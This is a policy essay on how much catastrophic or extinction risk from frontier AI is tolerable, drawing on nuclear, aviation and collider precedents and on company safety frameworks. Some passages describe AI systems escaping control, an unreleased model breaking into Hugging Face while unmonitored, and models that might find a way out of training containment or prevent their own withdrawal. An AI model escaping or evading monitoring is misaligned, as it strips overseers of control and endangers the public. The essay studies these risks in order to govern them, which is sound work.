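Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety standard for AI in military and other safety-critical systems. They note that the older literature on risk didn't compare technologies with human error, because people couldn't do what a reactor does. Now that companies build AI to replace human labour, some people want to make average human performance the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that AI fails unpredictably and in ways that people don't, so engineers should assess it like any other dangerous technology. They add that misleading comparisons with people have already helped to excuse unreliable driverless cars.

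The objection that machines make different mistakes from people is strong against tests of skill but weaker against counts of actual harm. A system that identifies targets as accurately as a soldier in a test may still make mistakes in the field that no soldier would make. But a pedestrian with a broken leg is equally hurt whether the driver was drunk or the software misclassified them as a shadow, and Waymo's crash figures include both familiar and strange failures.

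Ignoring the human baseline would also mean ignoring the deaths human drivers would go on causing. The baseline is therefore best used as a minimum. A car should fail if it hurts more people than human drivers do. Even if it hurts fewer, it should still have to pass ordinary engineering checks, especially for faults that could affect a whole fleet.

This reply works only after driverless cars have driven enough to produce a meaningful count of injuries. It is little help in judging a weapon that armies rarely use, and no help with a system whose worst failure would happen only once.

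### Why the standard doesn't transfer to extinction

"Better than humans" gives a number for cars because people have driven trillions of miles and the police have recorded the crashes. For extinction, it isn't clear which humans to compare an AI with. They could be the people whose work it takes over, but a programmer or a translator has practically no chance of causing human extinction. The limit would then be practically zero, and no developer could show that a powerful system met it.

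The other possibility is humanity as a whole, which already runs some risk of destroying itself, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Nobody has a record to calculate that risk from. AI also wouldn't normally remove those weapons, whereas a driverless taxi replaces a human driver for that trip.

Another advantage of cars is that engineers can study many minor collisions for every serious injury. About 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. These minor collisions are an imperfect guide to serious ones, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger for serious crashes than for crashes in general. AI systems also make many small mistakes, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes.

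Learning from experience is also much slower for rare events. It would take about three million years without an extinction to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below one in a million, by the same calculation that gives 250 million miles for cars.

RAND's argument for early release also doesn't simply extend to frontier AI. In its comparison of two scenarios, releasing cars early saves an extra 520,000 lives. If early release had also added a 1 in 15,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would have cancelled the whole gain. Cars add no such risk, so regulators can let them improve in use.

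They can also take the cars off the road. A company that finds a fault can park its fleet or change the software, and Britain's Act provides sanctions if the company does neither. Some people may die before anyone notices the fault, but these steps stop the harm from growing. A developer can also withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own computers, though this helps only if the developer acts in time and the system can't prevent the withdrawal.

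A human baseline could still be useful where AI takes over a job in which people already risk a catastrophe, such as watching for incoming nuclear missiles. A government could compare the system's false-alarm rate with that of human crews. But no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear war, so the human record would give a rate for false alarms but not for nuclear war.

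## Experiments thought able to destroy the world

A few times, scientists have asked before running an experiment whether it might kill everyone. These cases are much closer in severity to frontier AI than reactors, airliners or driverless cars are. But no regulator had a limit ready to apply, and the tolerances people now quote come from a magazine interview and from physicists arguing about one machine.

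### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release energy and heat more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, recalls in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he worked on the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely".

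The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries it away. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the assumption that made a spreading fire more likely.

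Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler version. The air around a bomb would reach about 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of the Sun, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years. The Sun keeps burning because its heat escapes very slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

Konopinski and his colleagues wrote their report in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. That may be why Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that physicists did these calculations only after the test, and urged people to do better with AI and pathogen research. Matheny's claim contradicts Bethe, who told Horgan that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test.

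The report's own conclusion was slightly less certain. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and described further work as highly desirable.

### Compton's three in a million

The limit commonly quoted for the Trinity test comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* equates a risk of that size to about 7,000 expected deaths, based on the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

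Probably no one used this number in 1945. Kent found nothing in the 1946 analysis that could be used to derive a probability. Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

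However, Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the human race. AI Impacts notes that he lived for three more years and was still giving lectures in the month before he died. Kent concludes that Compton probably did give the figure. In 2000, Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that he thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

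These accounts are easy to reconcile if Compton gave Buck the number in 1959 but nobody applied it in 1945. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, so Compton may have gone on believing that there was a real risk. The estimate also came out just under the limit, which is a little suspicious. On this reading, the figure is evidence of what one senior scientist, looking back, thought worth risking to get the bomb during a world war, but not evidence that the decision to test ever depended on a limit of three in a million.

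### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. They focused mostly on a different possibility, the "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the planet.

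The committee had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. It also used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of collisions with cosmic rays to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years. These bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion in the final version of its paper, depending on the assumptions. A second group, writing for the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode and got a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

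An upper bound is only the largest risk consistent with the evidence, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. He objects to how the physicists interpreted these bounds. In its first draft, the Brookhaven committee said that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a 2 in 100 million risk of destroying the Earth, the chance of destroying it at some point would be about 63%.

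After Kent objected, the Brookhaven committee removed its reassurances and said it was not trying to decide what bound would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider, based partly on the first draft. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent thought that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment goes ahead. One of his two approaches to the question was to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing the six billion people then alive comes to 120 expected deaths, and he was sure no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". Kent argued that most people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss,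 so the gamble with everyone's lives should count as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

His second way was a consistency argument, with British policy on nuclear waste as the precedent:

1. The policy would not accept more than a one in a million yearly risk of an event that killed about five people.
2. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the limit should be a billion times stricter, or 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year.
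3. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at a population of ten billion, extinction would also cost about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them makes the limit another ten million times stricter, at 10⁻²² a year.

The second step is open to dispute. The waste policy protects the small group of people most at risk, so one could also read it as a limit on individual risk, which would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. Kent's limit is a billion times smaller because he counts total deaths, which is reasonable but not something the policy requires.

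He also concedes that his limits don't account for benefits, and that physics research might one day save many lives. But if the laboratory was relying on those benefits, it should have argued that the risk was worth taking, rather than telling the public that the risk was negligible.

### When the argument may be wrong

Could anyone ever show that a risk is below 1 in a quadrillion? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason for doubt. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

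P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's safety argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Using better physics to refine that estimate would barely change the total risk.

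A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that top journals get. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though staff try hard to get simple sums right.

This is a problem for defenders of CERN's much larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster there, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that low. Kent's limits are also hard to meet, because at the flaw rates above, physicists would need about four independent arguments for safety to get down to 10⁻¹⁵. Kent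 himself warned that the arguments from theory and from the Moon were not independent.

For AI, the point matters mainly for claims that the risk is low. If someone already thinks the risk is 10%, a small chance of error changes little. But suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk at one in a million. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

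### Altered microbes and rocks from Mars

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared the work would create a deadly germ. They could not calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and they did, although many disagreed. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, most of the work resumed under strict guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. Officials relaxed many of these guidelines over the following decades. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible given the lack of data.

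Research that makes dangerous pathogens more transmissible or deadly still has no numerical risk limit. Under a framework the US health department adopted in 2017, reviewers judged whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind and told officials to write a new policy.

In 2012 a panel advising the European Space Agency recommended that a mission returning samples from Mars should have less than a one in a million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle more than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre across. No spacecraft has yet brought samples back from Mars. The limit covers a leak, and a disaster would also require the sample to contain something alive that could survive on Earth and do harm. The chance of catastrophe from a mission that just met the limit would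 therefore be far below one in a million, though nobody can say how far.

| Case | Who decided | Who was consulted first | Limit or risk estimate first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | scientists and officials on a secret project | nobody outside it | limit, if Buck was right |
| Combined DNA | biologists, then their funder | lawyers, policymakers and 12 journalists | neither |
| Brookhaven collider | the laboratory and the US government | physicists whom the laboratory chose | estimate, and no limit followed |
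| Enhanced pathogens | US health officials | federal science advisers | no limit |
| Mars samples | space agencies | an expert panel | limit |

Setting the limit before estimating the risk matters because scientists who already have an estimate may be tempted to call that level of risk safe. The Brookhaven committee did this with a bound of 1 in 10,000. Kent wanted people to agree on a limit well in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. AI companies have a much larger stake in their own models than the Brookhaven physicists had in a collider.

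### The Compton constant

People who write about AI mostly use these cases to show that AI's estimated risks far exceed any that scientists have knowingly accepted. AI Impacts found very few attempts to state a tolerable chance of extinction. The highest was Aaronson's 2% for AI, still below the 5% to 10% that the median AI researcher gave in one survey for outcomes as bad as extinction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends keeping society's tolerance for AI risk near Compton's three in a million. It warns that officials who fear losing a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Compton took the opposite view, at least according to Buck's article, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But *Superintelligence Strategy* treats his limit as established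 history, and if the story is unreliable, the figure needs some other justification.

The physicist Max Tegmark has called on AI developers to calculate a "Compton constant", which he and his co-authors define in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They say developers also need to know how often they will take this risk, because the chance of staying in control shrinks each time. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's.

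The name is misleading because Tegmark's constant is an estimate of risk, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit on it. A company that calculated the constant would know how dangerous its system was, but would still have to decide how much danger was acceptable. Kent said the collider physicists had skipped that question.

The usual objection is that physicists had a solid theory from which to calculate the risk. AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating extinction risk and no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on either, and decision-makers have to use rough expert judgement. This is a good argument against ignoring AI risk until somebody can measure it,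 but it gives weaker support to a limit of three in a million, since rough judgement can't distinguish that from three in 100,000.

Some mathematicians hope to improve the theory. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the institute's scientific advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

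Even a good theory might not produce a probability. Bethe was certain about Trinity because he could show why the fire would go out, and he thought it was a mistake to put odds on the danger. AI developers can't yet give a comparable reason why a system much more capable than people would stay under control. In that respect they are more like the biologists of 1974, who stopped the experiments that worried them most until they had agreed on rules. In 2023 an open letter whose signatories included Russell asked AI developers for a similar pause, but they continued their work.

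## Frontier AI: the precedents its rule-makers have cited

The first rules for frontier AI use methods from other industries but not their numerical risk limits. Anthropic took the idea of graded danger levels from biology laboratories, and OpenAI is adopting safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But no frontier AI law sets a limit like the NRC's 1 in 2 million a year or HSE's 1 in 10,000, and at the end of 2025 no company's framework did either.

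### Commitments and laws

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Britain co-hosted the summit, and its safety regulator, HSE, also calls risks above its upper limits "intolerable". But the commitments contain no numbers or references to other industries. Each company could choose its own thresholds and define them by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

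*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Six others had promised to publish one but had not.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it defines by effects on things like public health and safety, without a death toll. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Under the code, a company decides whether a risk is acceptable in three steps:

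1. It divides each risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", to which it may add estimates of risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks come out as acceptable.

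European regulators require a company to have a risk tolerance but let the company choose it, whereas HSE sets the upper limit itself and leaves operators to work out how to stay below it.

California's SB 53 applies to any "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's marker for major industrial sites is also an accident that kills 50 people, but HSE adds a frequency of once in 5,000 years. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a frequency, and SB 53 sets only the severity. Nothing suggests that the legislators took the figure of 50 from HSE.

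California did draw on other industries for its disclosure rules. The expert report that its governor commissioned before the law was passed cited the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known about dangers and kept quiet. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Because developers write their own frameworks, a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

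New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with a slightly higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### How the companies define catastrophe

Most of the companies' own definitions start much higher. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, used nearly the same figures. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, chose a figure close to New York's.

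| | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| New York's bill, as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| xAI | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | thousands killed | hundreds of billions of dollars |

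A cyberattack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI says its safety measures also address lesser harms. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage and explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and Europe.

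Google DeepMind gives no figure. Its framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model may bring a "heightened risk of severe harm", and Stelling and colleagues complain that it defines neither phrase. People like Russell and Hubinger worry most that models might act against their developers' wishes. Google DeepMind described its levels for this danger as exploratory and attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

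None of these definitions separates a disaster that kills a few thousand people from one that kills everyone. The FAA's scale has the same gap, since its strictest limit applies to any number of deaths from two up, but this matters less in aviation because no airliner accident could kill everyone.

### Which industries the companies name

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A laboratory working with Ebola needs sealed suits and airlocks, while one working with harmless yeast needs only basic equipment such as a sink. Biosafety levels specify precautions but not a probability of escape, so Anthropic could not borrow a number from them. Assigning a biosafety level also depends on already knowing how dangerous the germ is, whereas an AI company has to find out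 how dangerous its new model is while building it.

The biosafety comparison has since become less prominent. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, puts the levels in an appendix. The policy centres on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports that Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company says that missing its roadmap goals would reflect poorly on it, but calls them "no hard commitments". Anthropic announced in April that a trust that elects most of its board can ask outsiders to review the Risk Reports.

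In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says its approach draws on two general standards for managing AI risk, the laws, industry practice and a proposal by the evaluator METR. It doesn't list any precedents from nuclear reactors or aircraft. The company says it considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it doesn't say what probability it would accept.

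### Why most of them use capability thresholds

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon of either kind, or if it can do all the laboratory work without a person. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

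Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because a company can test for them before release. It can give a model questions about growing a virus and compare the answers with an expert's. To estimate the chance of an attack, it would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are, and how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle because they are defined directly by what society cares about, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on those thresholds.

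Companies may also prefer thresholds like "meaningful help to a novice" to avoid bad publicity. A company that published a risk threshold would have to state how many deaths it was prepared to risk, and a journalist could put that number in a headline.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it, so a model's test score is only one input to a risk calculation. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar objection.

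Thresholds also depend on companies measuring capabilities correctly. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI hadn't been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS when it rated the hazard too low and so applied too weak a limit.

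OpenAI applied its top threshold to another model, Astra. The company paused work on the model in August 2026 after concluding that it might be Critical for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this, saying that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and later released the model. The threshold made OpenAI pause and add protection, but the public can't tell from it whether the remaining chance of a deadly attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

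Constantin reports that one of the safeguards, OpenAI's new monitoring, takes roughly 20% more computing power and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Anyone applying ALARP would know how much extra computing power the monitoring takes but would still need an estimate of how much risk it removed.

A company can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability when it was released in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version, published that August, left those thresholds out.

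### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains the clearest appeal to other industries. OpenAI wants structured safety documents, called safety cases, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and names aviation and nuclear power as the standard of rigour, but admits that matching them will be hard because new abilities emerge in complex ways.

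卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the process is meant to work:

1. The training team argues that its methods won't teach the model bad behaviour, that the model can't get out of its test environment, and that monitors would catch it misbehaving.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
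3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

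The dissent report is a sensible precaution against the problem Ord and colleagues described, that the real risk can be far higher than estimated if the argument behind the estimate is flawed. It would work better if the dissenter didn't work for the same company as the training team. Everyone who can veto a run also works for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator with no stake in the plant.

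The bigger difficulty is that the cases have to show a system is "acceptably safe", in the words of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and an OpenAI team has no figure for what counts as acceptable. A British reactor's operator can find at least a rough definition in the regulator's published figures. Without one, two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to proceed. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that Google DeepMind expected safety cases to supply their own targets, and the same complaint applies here.

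### Scoring the companies on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how far the companies are from the practice of other industries. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage.

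The criteria on risk tolerance belong to the second group. They cover whether a company describes the most risk it will accept, whether it expresses that limit as a severity combined with a probability, and whether it explains how it chose the limit.

| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
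| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | below 10% |

Meta came first on risk tolerance because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. It scored 75% for a description in words, but judging by the published scores, that counts for only about a quarter of the risk tolerance mark, and no company did well on the rest. None combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI got 10% on that criterion because it referred to a disaster affecting "thousands of people" without saying how likely it may be. Almost every company got zero for seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

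The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI wrote the benchmark and calls it aspirational. Even a company that copied the best practice of all its rivals would score only 54% overall and 39% for risk analysis. Frontier AI frameworks were also only about two years old. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written, so a careful company that publishes little would score below a careless one with good writers. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

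Some of the results are also out of date. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend on fine judgements about scoring, because anyone can check it by reading the twelve frameworks and looking for a probability.

### Marginal risk

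Most companies ask how much a model adds to existing dangers. Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe covered only harm that wouldn't have happened without the model. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it had listed. This marginal approach resembles older rules, including the NRC's comparison of reactors with other power plants and the French requirement that a new railway be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

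A new railway system replaces the old one, but a new AI model adds to the existing ones, so the baseline for judging new models can get looser over time.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a major cyberattack on hospitals, and a company lets each new model raise that by up to a tenth compared with the model before:

| Releases | Yearly chance of the attack | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
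| none | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.10 points |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 6.7% | 0.61 points |

Each release adds little risk and passes the same test, but after 20 releases the risk is nearly seven times what it was. If the company compared every model with the original 1%, the risk could not go above 1.1%.

Comparing a model with a rival's causes a related problem. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small" in such a case.

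Suppose 1,000 people a year ask one company's model for help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get help. A rival then releases an equally capable model that stops only 80%. If everyone who fails with the first model tries the second, about 208 people get help in total. If the first company then relaxes its safeguards to stop 81%, which is still more than the rival's, the total rises to 352. A company that met only the last of OpenAI's conditions could therefore do real harm while remaining more careful than its rival. The first condition should rule this out, but only if someone does the calculation and decides that 144 more people is a "meaningful" increase.

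There is a good case for using marginal risk anyway. If a model would only repeat what a chemistry textbook says, refusing to answer protects nobody and frustrates students. If a dangerous model is already free to download, attackers will use that one, and a rule that severely restricts everyone else's models mostly hurts the people defending hospitals. The calculation above would also change if determined attackers could get past the rival's safeguards by trying again, because they would all succeed there and the first company's strictness would achieve nothing.

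These arguments apply to misuse, where one model can substitute for another, but not to loss of control. If a rival has built a system that might escape human control, building a second one doesn't remove the first danger, and the first system's existence doesn't justify building the second.

Even for misuse, a fixed baseline avoids the worst of the problem. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the help it gives a novice still counts even if last year's chatbot gave the same help. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, so a company can cite a textbook but not a competitor's model. Since February, according to GovAI, Anthropic's Risk Reports have had to assess overall as well as marginal risk, which at least makes it possible to notice when many small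 increases in risk have added up.

### Proposals for using risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which risk thresholds help to set capability thresholds, but companies mainly use the capability thresholds to make decisions. Here is a made-up example of how that could work:

1. A regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people.
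2. Analysts expect 20 people a year to seek the model's help with such an attack, and expect safeguards to stop 19 of them.
3. The one who gets help must therefore have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.
4. The company sets its capability threshold at the test score where experts think a novice would reach that chance.

NRC staff did something similar when they worked out how rare a large early release of radioactivity had to be to keep deaths within the 0.1% goal. The exercise also makes people state their assumptions. If safeguards stopped only ten of the 20, the chance for each of the remaining ten would have to be below 1 in 100,000, so weaker safeguards would call for a lower capability threshold.

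But the 20 is a guess. If the real number were 200, the threshold would be ten times too lax. This is why Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to decide anything alone yet, though they would give the estimates more weight as they improve. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the first number. Özcan's comparison of four industries for the Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, supports leaving that choice to regulators, since government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in all four.

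Touzet and colleagues would go further and have independent experts audit developers' risk estimates, which regulators would then compare with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The FAA's ban on any single failure that could cause a catastrophe is such a guarantee, because it applies however unlikely the failure is.

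Copying aviation's one-in-a-billion limit without its ban on single failures that could bring down a plane would leave out the more demanding half of the rule. But the ban is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can check a plane's drawings to see whether one broken sensor could cause a crash, but nobody designed the inside of a large AI model part by part, so there are no drawings to check. Touzet and colleagues want urgent research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

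Until that research succeeds, any firm guarantees will have to be about a model's surroundings. For example, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and an inspector could check that without understanding the model. This guarantee is much weaker than the FAA's, because a capable enough model might find a way out that the inspector hadn't thought of.

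## Calculating a tolerable extinction probability from each precedent

The first rules for frontier AI don't specify a tolerable probability of extinction. The table below shows what each precedent would allow, calculated from published limits and an assumed world population of eight billion. These calculations are new, and no regulator has endorsed the results. The last column compares each result with 1% a year, which is Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade, spread evenly over the ten years.

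| Precedent | Published limit | Calculation | Yearly chance of extinction allowed | How far 1% a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | same number | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| British public | 1 in 10,000 a year | same number | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| American workers (OSHA) | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 0.001 ÷ 45 | 1 in 45,000 | 450 times |
| Airliners (FAA), for one AI system | 1 in a billion per hour | 10⁻⁹ × 8,766 hours | 1 in 114,000 | 1,140 times |
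| Neighbours of Dutch plants | 1 in a million a year | same number | 1 in a million | 10,000 times |
| Neighbours of US reactors (NRC) | 0.1% of an accident risk of 1 in 2,000 a year | 0.001 × 0.0005 | 1 in 2 million | 20,000 times |
| US pollution (EPA, strict end) | 1 in a million over 70 years | 0.000001 ÷ 70 | 1 in 70 million | 700,000 times |
| British F-N marker, slope −1 | 50 deaths once in 5,000 years | 0.0002 × (50 ÷ 8 billion) | 1.3 in a trillion | 8 billion times |
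| British F-N marker, slope −2 | 50 deaths once in 5,000 years | 0.0002 × (50 ÷ 8 billion)² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | about 10¹⁸ times |
| Dutch F-N rule | 0.001/*N*² a year | 0.001 ÷ (8 billion)² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 6 × 10²⁰ times |

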